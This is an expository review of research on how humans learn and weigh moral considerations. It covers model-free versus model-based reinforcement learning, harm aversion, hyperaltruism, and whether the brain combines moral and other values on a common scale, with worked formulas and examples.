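Here *Q(s,a)* is the stored value of action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the reward that follows (negative for a punishment), and η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. In Cushman's example, an action with a stored value of 1.3 brings a reward of 2.0, and the stored value rises to 1.5, which implies a learning rate of about 0.29. The learner also treats the stored value of the next action as a reward, so value spreads backwards along a chain of actions to account for rewards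 that arrive several steps later. The learner stores these values but keeps no record of what each action leads to.

A model-based learner does keep such a record. It stores which outcomes tend to follow each action and how good each outcome is, and works out the value of an action when it needs it:

$$V(s,a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid s,a)\,u(o)$$

One way to value an action is to multiply the value *u* of each possible outcome *o* by its probability and add up the results. This calculation adapts at once to new information, but it becomes very long when there are many actions and outcomes.

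The two methods often lead to the same action, but they lead to different actions when circumstances change. Experimenters have trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, fed them until they lost interest in food, and then put them back with the lever. Under some conditions the rats keep pressing. A model-free learner would do this, because nothing has yet lowered the stored value of pressing. Under other conditions the rats stop, as a model-based learner would.

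### The footbridge in numbers

The two values can conflict on the footbridge, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a child pushes other children ten times, and each push ends in tears and a scolding, an outcome worth −1. With a learning rate of 0.3, the stored value of pushing falls from 0 to −0.3 after the first push, −0.51 after the second and about −0.97 after the tenth. The child has no such history with throwing a switch or doing nothing, so the stored values of both stay at 0.

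We also count each death in the dilemma as −1, because strangers in a story matter much less to people than real ones. If the man's body has a 90% chance of stopping the trolley, the calculated value of pushing him is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−6) = −1.5, compared with −5 for doing nothing. The last two columns below combine the calculated and stored values, giving the calculated value a weight of 0.5 or 0.2 and the stored value the remainder.

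| Option | Stored value | Calculated value | Combined, weight 0.5 | Combined, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −0.97 | −1.5 | −1.24 | −1.08 |
| Throw the switch | 0 | −1 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −5 | −2.50 | −1.00 |

This person would push the man if the weight were 0.5. If it were 0.2, they would refuse to push but still throw the switch.

*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) counts learning from actions and learning from outcomes as two of three systems that influence whether a person chooses an action. The third, called Pavlovian, is an inborn tendency to hold back when something bad seems likely. Each system gives the action a value, and a higher total makes the person more likely to choose it.

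Cushman and Crockett also try to explain why people object more to harm as a means than to harm as a side effect. Crockett compares a switch that diverts the trolley onto a man with a switch that opens a trapdoor and drops a man into the trolley's path. Both kill one person and save five, and neither requires pushing anyone, yet people judge using the trapdoor to be worse. According to Cushman, the trapdoor plan includes the subgoal of harming a person, and people have learned that pursuing such subgoals turns out badly.

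Crockett suggests that people object to the trapdoor because they tend to stop following a line of thought when it reaches something awful. On the side track, the death and the rescue lie on separate branches of the decision tree, so someone who ignores the death still counts the five survivors, and the total rises from 5 − 1 = 4 to 5. With the trapdoor, the rescue depends on the death and lies beyond it on the same branch, so someone who stops at the death counts neither, and the total falls to 0. If Crockett is right, this objection comes from an unfinished calculation, and explaining it doesn't require a separate value for the action.

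### Aversion to harmless acts

If people store values for actions, they should dislike performing a typically harmful act even when they know it will hurt nobody. Cushman, Gray and colleagues tested this in *Simulating Murder* (2012) with 108 volunteers. One group performed five pretend attacks, including hitting a plastic pipe under a man's trouser leg with a hammer, firing a replica handgun in his face and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do the same, and a third performed similar but innocent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The researchers measured how strongly the volunteers' blood vessels resisted blood flow, because this resistance increases when people feel threatened.

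Just before the acts, resistance averaged 75 units above its resting level in people about to perform an attack, 34 in people about to watch one and 29 in the innocent group. Imagining a victim's pain should have affected performers and watchers about equally, so the gap suggests an aversion to performing the act. However, performers and watchers reported similar amounts of negative feeling, and the physical measurements exclude 33 people because of equipment faults and other problems. The performers may also have disliked aiming a gun at a stranger's face, regardless of what they had learned from past punishments.

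People with stronger physical reactions approved of fewer sacrifices in moral dilemmas (a correlation of −0.32 across 71 people). But in a separate experiment, people who reacted more strongly to mental arithmetic also approved less of pushing someone off a sinking lifeboat. The correlation may therefore reflect how strongly a person reacts to any stress.

Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) studied the link to judgment by using questionnaires to ask people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, which hurts nobody, and about seeing a footballer break his leg, which involves no act of their own. According to Cushman, aversion to the acts strongly predicted rejecting sacrifices, even when the questionnaires were two years apart, while aversion to the outcomes predicted it weakly at best. In *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, Miller and Cushman (2013) argue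 that people condemn harm by others partly because they would hate to do it themselves.

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that people find many actions aversive without judging them wrong. Unblocking a drain is unpleasant, for example, but nobody condemns a plumber for it. A moral judgment must therefore require something besides a bad stored value. Ayars also points out that there is little evidence for the theory's central prediction, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge differently, all else being equal. The pretend attacks don't provide this evidence, because the researchers measured people's existing aversion, not how they acquired it.

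### Learning to spare someone else pain

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, observed volunteers as they learned to avoid electric shocks, in some blocks for themselves and in others for a stranger. On each trial, a volunteer chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its usual coloured zone about 70% of the time and to the other zone about 30% of the time. The volunteer then chose between two more pictures, and the result was either a shock or no shock. At the end, the researchers actually delivered 10% of the shocks.

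A person's choice after a rare transition shows how they learn. If the first picture leads to the zone it rarely leads to and a shock follows, a model-free learner avoids that picture next time because choosing it ended badly. A model-based learner chooses it again because it usually leads to a different zone.

The 36 people in the final analysis made 9,792 choices and used both methods. In the best-fitting model, the weight on model-based learning was 0.55 when people were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. The difference came mainly from trials after a shock, when people were quicker to abandon a choice that had hurt the stranger than one that had hurt themselves. It is therefore unlikely that people were just making less effort for the stranger, though Lockwood and colleagues don't rule it out. They also acknowledge that a more complex model of the task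 can produce behaviour that looks model-free.

The brain scans showed prediction errors in the ventral striatum for both recipients. In a cluster in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, the signal rose when the stranger unexpectedly escaped a shock but fell when the volunteer unexpectedly escaped one. The subgenual anterior cingulate cortex (sgACC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, was more active when volunteers repeated a choice that had spared the stranger than when they switched away from it. This difference did not appear when they were protecting themselves.

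Lockwood and colleagues then compared learning with moral judgment. People who more strongly rejected harming an innocent person for the greater good also tended to be more model-free when learning for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37), which fits Cushman's theory. Contrary to the theory, however, model-free learning was associated with judging acts by how much the victim suffers, and not significantly with judging them by how unpleasant they would be to perform. As Lockwood and colleagues note, a model-free learner responds directly to recent outcomes. The link between model-free learning and deontological judgment is therefore looser than the contrast between actions and outcomes suggests.

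### Learning from other people's cheating

People also learn from what others do. In *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation* (Benistant, Guigon and colleagues, 2026), people in a scanner saw a die roll and then reported either the true number or a false one that always paid more. They first made 50 choices alone. In two later blocks, they alternated between making their own choices and predicting, for money, whether members of a group had cheated. The group was really a computer simulation that cheated 88% of the time in one block and 22% in the other, and the order of the two blocks was random.

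To describe the choices, the researchers compared two formulas for the value of cheating relative to honesty. With a fixed moral cost *m*, the value is

$$w(x_{\text{cheat}}-x_{\text{honest}})-m$$

where *x* is the payment for each report and *w* is the weight a person gives to money. With a variable moral cost, the last term is *m* times *x*<sub>cheat</sub>, so cheating for a larger payment costs more. Suppose that cheating pays €4 instead of €2 in one trial and €10 instead of €8 in another. The gain is €2 both times, so a person with a fixed cost is equally tempted. For a person with a variable cost, the moral cost is two and a half times as large in the second trial.

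The fixed cost fitted better, with a probability of 0.999 that it was the more common pattern among participants. But this comparison left out three people whose answers never varied when they were alone. Anyone who would never cheat would also have been excluded, so the result can't show that everyone would cheat for a large enough reward. The variable cost fitted better for two people from an earlier pilot, whose choices the researchers used to build the simulated groups.

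Participants cheated in 55.3% of trials when alone, 69.6% alongside the dishonest group and 60% alongside the honest one. The difference between the solo and honest-group rates was not significant. Because the solo block always came first, comparing the two groups gives more reliable evidence that dishonest company increased cheating.

Benistant and colleagues tested whether this company changed people's own weights *w* and *m* or only added a separate bias towards what others would do. The best model added a bias equal to the learned probability that others would cheat, multiplied by a measure of the person's conformity. With the average estimates (0.235 for *w*, 0.727 for *m* and 0.473 for conformity), a person alone would start to favour cheating at a gain of about €3.10. If the person expected others to cheat 88% of the time, the threshold would fall to about €1.30.

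The researchers conclude that observing others biased how participants valued cheating without changing their established preferences. This conclusion is less certain than the change in behaviour, because adding 0.4 to the value of cheating has the same effect on a single choice as subtracting 0.4 from its moral cost. The models differ only in how the influence varies with the payments and over time, and the researchers urge caution because their method recovered some of the estimates poorly. Ten participants also said afterwards that cheating had seemed immoral to them at the start but not at the end. A final block of choices made alone would have tested whether the original moral cost returned once the group had gone.

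The scans gave limited support to the model. Signals of prediction errors about the group appeared in the ventral striatum, but no region tracked the bias across participants as a whole. In parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex, a stronger response to the bias was associated with less conformity.

### Two learners and one reward

Two learners may both be learning about the same reward, so evidence for two learners is not evidence for two objectives. Cushman himself notes that "for both types of algorithm, value ultimately represents reward". *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes the two algorithms as alternative ways to estimate the same value.

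Suppose the child in the footbridge example learned only from the other children's tears. The stored value and the calculated value then both measure harm to people, and they conflict on the footbridge only because the stored value reflects pushes in a playground. If the child learned only from the scoldings, the stored value measures trouble for the child while the calculated value still measures harm to others, so the child has two objectives. The table would contain the same numbers in either case, so we cannot tell from the conflict whether the child learned from the tears or the scoldings.

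The shock experiment has the same limitation. Both methods of learning served the single goal of avoiding shocks, and simulated agents that used just one method ended up with similar numbers of shocks whichever method it was. The mixture of methods that people used is therefore not evidence about whether they had more than one goal.

A preference for rules can itself come from learning about outcomes. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,328 people. Each person faced 13 realistic dilemmas between obeying a moral rule and doing what cost-benefit reasoning favoured, and read what happened after each choice. Cost-benefit choices always turned out well for one group, and rule-following always did for the other. In the first experiment, the share of cost-benefit choices rose from 51.8%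 to 68.2% in the first group and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% in the second. Maier and colleagues suggest that even people who insist on following rules regardless of consequences may have learned to do so from consequences.

The same experiments are evidence against simply equating rules with model-free learning. Most people's choices fitted a model that tracks the probabilities of good and bad outcomes, and the experience did not measurably change how people felt about harmless pretend violence. However, thirteen stories may be too few to change feelings formed over a whole childhood, and the researchers did not design the experiments to separate the two kinds of learning.

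### Where the teaching signal comes from

The source of the reward matters more to the question of a moral objective than the number of learning systems. One candidate is other people's distress. The psychologist James Blair proposed that people naturally find crying and expressions of pain unpleasant to witness, so children come to dislike the acts that usually cause them. Cushman cites evidence that psychopaths respond weakly to such distress and have trouble learning to avoid actions with bad results. Empathy would then be needed to acquire the aversion, even if the act alone can trigger it later.

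Punishment and approval could teach as well. In experiments that Cushman cites, the brain responded to approval for giving to charity much as it does to money. But a child who learns from distress should come to avoid hurting people even in secret, while one who learns only from punishment might avoid only the acts that adults notice.

Direct experience can't be the only source of these aversions, since most people who recoil from firing a replica gun at someone have never shot anybody. They may have learned by watching others or being told what happens. Crockett suggests that the model-based system can also train the model-free one by simulating the results of an act, so reasoning about consequences could create a lasting aversion. Some aversions may involve little learning. Cushman points to disgust at incest between siblings, which seems to depend partly on an evolved mechanism for recognising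 kin.

In the theory of Maier and colleagues, people learn from their own judgments of how right or wrong their past decisions were. This explains how someone can learn without praise or blame from others, but it requires that the person can already rank results as better or worse. Such learning can change which strategy a person uses, but it doesn't explain where that ranking came from.

Studies of brain damage provide evidence that learning a moral disposition differs from acting on one. *Anterior cingulate cortex* (Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps, 2020) reports that monkeys without an anterior cingulate cortex could not learn which new actions helped others, but still performed the helpful actions they had learned before. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, human patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were less accurate at learning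 to win rewards for another person than for nobody. Damage to the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex in particular disrupted learning for others, both when outcomes were better than expected and when they were worse.

Koenigs and colleagues found that patients with vmPFC damage approved more sacrifices. Poor learning is unlikely to explain this, because people injured in adulthood should keep an aversion they acquired in childhood. Crockett proposes instead that the damaged region normally brings stored values into the judgment.

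A man who learned not to steal by being punished may return a lost wallet even when nobody could ever find out he had it, like the tourists who keep tipping abroad. Punishment shaped his honesty, but he doesn't now rank his options by how much punishment each would bring.

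## Whether moral considerations are combined into one value

Someone who recoils from pushing a man off a bridge but also cares how many people die must still reach one verdict. According to the common currency hypothesis, the brain converts both considerations to a single scale of value and compares the options on it. Supporters usually hold that the brain also places money, food, effort and waiting on this scale, which would explain how people can choose between things as different as a pay rise and a longer holiday.

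Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, criticise the hypothesis, but they also define its central term. A common-currency value is a single number that applies to goods of every kind. It belongs to the option itself, so it should not change when the alternatives do. Three rival hypotheses each reject part of this picture:

| Hypothesis | How a person decides whether to kill one to save five |
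|---|---|
| Common currency | The brain puts the lives and the aversion to killing on one scale, totals each option and favours the higher total |
| Winner takes control | The two responses compete, and the stronger one alone determines the judgment |
| Attribute by attribute | The person compares the options on deaths, then on how the deaths come about, without a total for either option |
| Separate moral circuits | The brain values moral considerations in different regions from money or food |

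When several weak considerations oppose a strong one, adding them all up can lead to a different judgment from following only the strongest. Suppose an aversion to killing has a strength of 3, and two reasons in favour of the act have a strength of 2 each. A person who adds them up approves of the act, because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, while a person who follows only the strongest rejects it.

Even if the brain computes moral value in separate moral circuits, it could still add moral considerations together there. A moral objective only requires that moral considerations share a scale. Someone could rank every act by how right it is without being able to measure rightness and money on the same scale.

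### Lives and probabilities

Greene and the psychologist Amitai Shenhav first looked for a combined value in choices under risk. In *Moral Judgments Recruit Domain-General Valuation Mechanisms* (2010), they scanned people who were judging choices that varied in the number of lives at stake and the probability of losing them. Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, report that activity in the vmPFC and striatum in that study tracked the expected number of deaths, as it tracks the expected payoff of financial gambles. The Harvard Gazette (2010) presented the finding as evidence that at least some moral decisions rely on general mechanisms for evaluating choices rather than on a special "moral faculty".

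However, the number of deaths and their probability are two features of the same bad outcome, so a brain could multiply them without weighing different moral considerations against each other. Ugazio and colleagues add that the expected number of deaths is the same for everyone, so a signal that tracks it doesn't explain why people disagree.

### Better results and worse feelings

*Integrative Moral Judgment* (Shenhav and Greene, 2014) used sacrificial dilemmas. It analysed data from 35 of the 39 people recruited, who each read 48 dilemmas in the scanner. After each one, they answered one of three questions on a four-point scale: which option would produce better results, which they would feel worse about doing, or which was more morally acceptable. The question appeared only on the last screen, so people read each story without knowing what they would have to judge.

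The researchers then predicted each person's acceptability ratings from the average ratings that other participants had given the same dilemma on the other two questions. For the harmful option, the prediction was

$$A = \text{constant} + 0.60\,R - 0.30\,F$$

where *A* is how acceptable the option is, *R* is how much better its results are and *F* is how much worse it feels. If a second dilemma scores one point higher than the first on both *R* and *F*, the formula makes its harmful option 0.30 points more acceptable.

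Across the 48 dilemmas, acceptability correlated slightly more strongly with feelings (−0.60) than with results (0.52). Ratings of feelings covered the whole scale, while ratings of results bunched near the top because nearly everyone agreed that saving more lives produced better results. The findings therefore do not show that results matter twice as much as feelings.

Shenhav and Greene interpret the two weights as a sign that people integrate both considerations. But the weights could be almost the same if the considerations competed and only the winner determined each judgment. Suppose a person judged two thirds of the dilemmas purely by results and one third purely by feelings. Averaged over many judgments, their ratings would follow 0.67*R* − 0.33*F*, even though they never combined the two. The regression recovers only the average, so it can't distinguish a compromise on every dilemma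 from a mixture of one-sided verdicts. The spread of the ratings might help, because one-sided verdicts should be more extreme than compromises.

The scans provide separate evidence, because the vmPFC was more active when people judged overall acceptability than when they judged results or feelings alone. If the region only generated emotion, the question about feelings should have activated it at least as much. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the difference, because people took longer to judge feelings (5.1 seconds on average) than acceptability (4.5 seconds), and the analysis controlled for response time.

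The amygdala was more active when people felt worse about the harmful option and, in the overall judgments, when they found it less acceptable. The first effect was significant in the left amygdala and the second in the right, although both appeared in an overlapping part of the left amygdala at a much looser statistical threshold. Activity in the amygdala and the vmPFC was also correlated, most strongly when people judged how they felt, less when they judged acceptability and least when they judged results. This pattern would be expected if the vmPFC receives an emotional signal from the amygdala and combines it with other information.

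None of this shows that the vmPFC computes a sum. Shenhav and Greene acknowledge that they could not model the combination directly, because each person answered only one question about each dilemma. They also have to explain why damage to the vmPFC makes people approve more sacrifices instead of disrupting their judgment in general. They suggest that reasoning about results can influence a judgment without the vmPFC, whereas the amygdala's signals act mainly through it. This would explain the effect of the damage, but it weakens the common currency hypothesis, because the judgment would then not depend only on a total in the vmPFC.

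Hutcherson and colleagues (2015) came closer to observing a combined value in *Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas Are Encoded in Separate Areas*. Participants appraised actions separately for emotion and for usefulness, then made difficult moral judgments about combinations of those actions. Activity in the anterior cingulate, the insula and the superior temporal gyrus tracked the emotional appraisals, while activity in the TPJ and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex tracked the utilitarian ones. Activity in the front part of the vmPFC tracked overall moral value. Hutcherson and colleagues conclude that the brain computes the two appraisals independently and in parallel, then integrates them in the vmPFC.

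The two experiments link the emotional response to different regions, but their results for the vmPFC agree. The common currency hypothesis predicts a signal that follows the overall value. However, such a signal doesn't rule out a contest between appraisals, because a region that carried only the winning appraisal on each trial would also correlate with the total over many trials.

### Money against electric shocks

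Crockett measured the weight of a moral consideration by giving it a price. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, had people choose between different amounts of money for themselves and different numbers of painful electric shocks. On some trials the shocks were for the person choosing, and on others they were for an anonymous stranger. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, write out the model that best described the choices:

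$$V(\text{harm})=(1-\kappa)\,\Delta m-\kappa\,\Delta s$$

$$P(\text{harm})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta V(\text{harm})}}$$

Here Δ*m* and Δ*s* are the extra money and extra shocks that come with the more harmful option. The harm-aversion parameter κ sets the exchange rate between money and pain, and each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. The second line turns the value into a probability of choosing the harmful option, and a larger β means the person's choices follow the value more consistently.

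Suppose someone has a κ of 0.4 for their own pain and 0.6 for a stranger's, and can earn 10 units of money for 10 extra shocks. The offer's value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 if the shocks are for themselves and 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 if they are for the stranger. With a β of 1, this person would accept the offer 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. Their price per shock is κ/(1 − κ), which is about 0.67 for their own shocks and 1.5 for the stranger's.

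In two studies, Crockett and colleagues found that most people gave more weight to a stranger's pain than to their own. They paid more to reduce the stranger's shocks and demanded more money to increase them, a pattern the researchers call hyperaltruism. People also took longer to decide when the choice affected the stranger.

The model includes a veto as a special case. If κ is 1, money has no weight, so no payment will make a person agree to a shock. The people who demanded more compensation were still willing to accept some amount, so they were not applying a veto to shocks of this kind, though they might apply one to more serious harms.

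A high κ for strangers could mean that their pain weighs more, or that money earned by hurting them is worth less. The parameter can't distinguish these explanations, because it appears in both terms. Yu and colleagues describe a scanning study that Crockett's group published in 2017 to separate them. The insula and the anterior cingulate responded to anticipated pain, but no region's response to the stranger's pain, relative to the chooser's own, was greater in more hyperaltruistic people. In those people, however, the dorsal (upper) striatum responded less to money earned by shocking the stranger than to money earned by shocking themselves. The brain therefore seems to combine profit and moral concern by reducing the value of the profit, instead of subtracting a separate amount for the harm.

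These choices are actions rather than moral judgments, so *V* measures what a person wants overall, including but not limited to what they want for moral reasons. The 2017 study came closer to measuring moral judgment by asking participants how blameworthy other people's choices were. Participants assigned more blame when a choice caused more pain and less when it brought more profit, so pain and profit had opposite effects on blame, as they did on choices.

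A model with one overall value can also include more than one moral cost. In *Neural basis of corruption in power-holders*, participants decided whether to accept bribes. The model of their choices used a single subjective value that included one cost for conniving with the briber and another for harming a third party.

However, the exchange rates change with the situation. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* reports that the extra concern for the stranger disappeared when people chose between losing different amounts of money instead of gaining them. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, people divided shocks between themselves and someone else, and only 15 of 47 (32%) kept more than half, whereas over half of the people in Crockett's task were hyperaltruistic. The researchers suggest that people are especially reluctant to profit from another's pain.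 *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* replicated hyperaltruism but found that people were unwilling to harm themselves for another's benefit. The brain could still use one scale within each situation. But the content sense of optimising requires the scale to measure the same moral value in every situation, and it doesn't if the weight of a stranger's pain depends on whether the chooser is gaining or losing money.

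### Lives and money on different scales

Ugazio and colleagues tested whether moral and financial values use the same brain regions when people don't have to trade one for the other. They gave 25 students two tasks with the same structure. In the financial task, the students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. In the moral task, they could end a coma patient's life support and use the organs to save up to ten people, or leave the patient alive and let the group die. The patient's criminal record ranged from none to that of a serial killer. The value of saving the group was

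$$V=\frac{n}{1+K D}$$

where *n* is the number of people in the group, *D* reflects the student's own rating of the patient's moral deservingness, and *K* is how strongly deservingness reduces the value of saving the others. The formula for money was identical, with the amount in place of *n* and the perceived delay in place of *D*.

The estimates of *K* in the moral task ranged from 0.093 to 7.08. If *D* is 50, saving ten people is worth about 1.8 to the student with the lowest *K* and about 0.03 to the one with the highest, a difference of more than sixtyfold. People can also differ in more than a single weight. Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey found in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* that different people consistently applied different moral strategies when deciding how to repay someone's trust. An experiment that assumes one formula for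 everybody could therefore miss a value signal or find an average that doesn't describe any individual.

Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, including the vmPFC, tracked the value of money but not the value of saving the group. Activity in the right TPJ, the right dlPFC and the posterior cingulate rose as the value of saving the group fell, that is, as the case for sparing the patient grew stronger. This relation was specific to the moral task. Activity in the anterior cingulate and the insula rose with the value of saving the group, but not significantly more strongly than with the value of money. No region responded significantly to both kinds of value.

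Ugazio and colleagues conclude that the brain values lives and money in "(at least partially) distinct neural currencies". They also found no correlation between a student's *K* for lives and their *K* for money, which they take as a hint that the two valuations are independent. This is weak evidence, because a person's impatience and their view of criminals are different weights, which need not be correlated even if the brain uses one scale for both.

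The scans are better evidence, but they count against a common currency for lives and money more than against a moral objective. The students' choices still fitted a formula that combines the number of lives and the patient's deservingness into one value. It is also unclear whether the right TPJ is specialised for moral value, because only the moral task required thinking about other people, and Ugazio and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their design which difference between the tasks mattered. They also accept that the vmPFC may combine moral and financial values when people have to weigh one against the other.

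### Choosing without computing values

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain routinely computes common-currency values, even for a choice between apples and oranges. Economists generally claim only that people choose as if they were comparing values, whereas many neuroscientists have assumed that the values exist in the brain and have searched for them.

Hayden and Niv point out that people can choose without combining everything into one value. Someone looking for a flat could pick the one that is best on a single attribute, such as price, or compare the flats on each attribute and take the one that is best on the most attributes. In experiments where people uncover information piece by piece, they tend to look at one attribute across all the options before moving to the next attribute, rather than working out the worth of one option at a time.

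Brain signals that correlate with value may reflect something else, such as attention or a planned action. Much of the evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, which overlaps with the vmPFC. In an early study of monkeys, neurons there responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. The neurons seem to have signalled which reward the animal preferred more than the value of each reward. If the signal is already the result of a comparison, it is unclear what the comparison was based on.

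Values in a common currency should also be additive. If neurons encode the value of juice, their response to two 0.05 ml offers presented together should resemble their response to a single 0.10 ml offer, even when the animal has never seen that pair of offers. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested this. A moral version of the test could compare responses to saving two separate groups of five and saving one group of ten. A harder version could test whether the response to an act that is both a lie and a theft can be predicted from the responses to each alone.

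Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals and people often learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that stores only tendencies to act might end with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would always get the most juice, but you couldn't tell from those strengths that the second action is better than the first or that the last two are equally good. In an experiment that Hayden and Niv cite, people learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and separately which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing option, they tended to choose the punishing one, apparently because they had got used to choosing it over the other punishing option. People who had learned the options' values would have chosen the rewarding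 one.

However, *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that value signals in this region affect economic choices, which answers the objection that they might be by-products in that setting. The scans of moral judgment by Shenhav and Greene and by Hutcherson and colleagues are only correlational, so Hayden and Niv's objections apply to them in full. The vmPFC activity could reflect the verdict a person is reaching instead of a value that leads to it.

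### Comparing options or attributes

Much of the recent work uses the drift-diffusion model, which describes a decision as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The evidence starts between two boundaries, one for each response, and drifts towards one of them while random noise pushes it back and forth. The person responds when it reaches a boundary. The model has four main parameters: the drift rate δ, which is the average speed of accumulation; the threshold α, which is the distance between the boundaries; the starting point; and the time that the person spends on perceiving the options and pressing the button. If the evidence starts midway and the noise has a standard size, the probability of reaching the boundary that the drift favours is

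$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\delta}}$$

This is the same curve as in Crockett's choice rule, with the threshold in place of β. The drift-diffusion model also predicts how long decisions take.

Researchers can make the drift rate depend on whatever they think people compare. In *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 34 people who repeatedly chose between passing along a true answer and a false one that often paid more. In their model, the drift rate depended on two separately weighted factors: the difference in payment and how often the person had chosen each answer before.

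Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, used this method to test whether people compare whole options or individual attributes. In the scanner, 35 people chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later, and between keeping money for someone close (often themselves) and sharing a larger sum with someone more distant. The option-wise model valued each reward by dividing its size by a factor that grew with the delay or social distance, and the drift rate depended on the difference between the two values. In the attribute-wise model, the drift rate was a weighted sum of the difference in money and the difference in delay or distance.

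When the researchers fitted both models to 90% of the trials about delay, the attribute-wise model correctly predicted 80% of the remaining choices and the option-wise model 76%. The models did equally well on the choices about sharing. In both tasks, some people's choices fit one model better and other people's fit the other. Across the group, activity in the striatum correlated with both kinds of comparison, but in each person it followed the strategy that best explained their choices. In a second experiment, a drug that blocks dopamine made people rely less on their preferred strategy.

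These results challenge the assumption that the striatum always signals the value of each option. They are less damaging to the idea of a single combined quantity, because the weighted sum of differences is itself one number. With fixed weights, it is even the same number that an option-wise comparison would give:

$$w_1(x_1-y_1)+w_2(x_2-y_2)=(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)-(w_1y_1+w_2y_2)$$

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the attributes of one option and *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> those of the other. For example, someone might choose between €3 today and €5 in 90 days, giving each euro a weight of 1 and each day of delay a weight of −0.02. If they compare the options one attribute at a time, the later payment gains 2 for the extra money and loses 1.8 for the delay, so it is 0.2 ahead. If they value each option first and then compare, the later payment is worth 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 and the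 earlier one 3, so the difference is again 0.2.

The two models in the experiment made different predictions because one adds the delay and the other divides by it. A better fit for the first might therefore show only that delay has an additive effect. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek do have some evidence about the process itself, from an earlier dataset that recorded eye movements. The difference in fit between the models was weakly correlated (0.21) with whether people looked from attribute to attribute or took in one option at a time. Neither task was a moral dilemma, and it is still not known whether anyone compares lives and rights attribute by attribute.

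### Moral severity and picture size

*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most carefully controlled support for the hypothesis of separate moral circuits. In the study, 53 people made moral and perceptual choices about the same pictures. Before the scan, each person rated 73 pictures of social situations, such as a robbery or a sports match, for how severe a moral violation they showed and how much of a frame they covered. The researchers had edited the pictures so that severity and size were unrelated. In the scanner, people saw 320 pairs of pictures. In some blocks of trials they chose the picture showing the more severe violation, and in others the larger one, using the same buttons.

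Zhu and colleagues defined conflict as 100% minus the difference between the two pictures. In the moral trials, the ratings differed by 28, 20, 12 or 4 percentage points, so the closest pairs had the most conflict. People were slower and less accurate when the pictures were closer on the feature they had to judge, and the other feature had no significant effect.

The same drift-diffusion model, out of four, best fitted both kinds of choice. It had a fixed threshold and a drift rate δ = *kE*, where *E* is the difference between the pictures and *k* is how efficiently a person uses it. With invented values of 5 for *k* and 2 for the threshold, a difference of 28 points gives a drift rate of 1.4 and the right answer 94% of the time, after about 0.6 seconds of accumulating evidence. A difference of 4 points gives a drift rate of 0.2 and the right answer 60% of the time, after about 1 second.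 People who were more efficient in one task tended to be more efficient in the other (a correlation of 0.45 for *k*), and so did people who were more cautious (0.54 for the threshold).

The brain activity was less similar. As moral conflict increased, activity rose in the back part of the right TPJ, the dlPFC and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. As perceptual conflict increased, activity fell in the front part of the right TPJ and in the left TPJ, and changed in the visual areas at the back of the brain. No region responded significantly to both kinds of conflict. The two clusters in the right TPJ responded in opposite directions, but they are adjacent and do not overlap, so the same patch of cortex did not reverse its response. Activity tracked response time in largely the same regions in both tasks.

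Zhu and colleagues conclude that the brain has a system specialised for moral conflict. The social brain hypothesis predicts this, since it holds that the demands of living in groups shaped particular neural processes for social information. The researchers present their result as a choice between this hypothesis and a common currency, reasoning that a common scale might by "logical extension" cover perceptual information too.

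That extension is doubtful. A common currency is supposed to let people weigh the things they care about against each other. Nobody in the experiment cared how large a picture was, and no trial required anyone to weigh size against severity. The brain could value money, food and suffering on one scale and still judge area by other means.

Conflict also differs from value, because it depends on how close two ratings are and not on how bad the acts are. Two mild violations that a person rates at 10% and 14% produce the same conflict as two terrible ones at 90% and 94%. A region could therefore signal how bad each act is without responding to conflict. Zhu and colleagues also looked for regions that tracked the severity of the picture a person chose, and found no significant response in the vmPFC or the striatum. This result bears more directly on the hypothesis, but the task required little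 combining of considerations. People compared the pictures on one feature, which they had already rated for every picture before the scan, so they could have weighed intention, harm and responsibility then. The researchers say they studied how people resolve a conflict, not how they construct a value.

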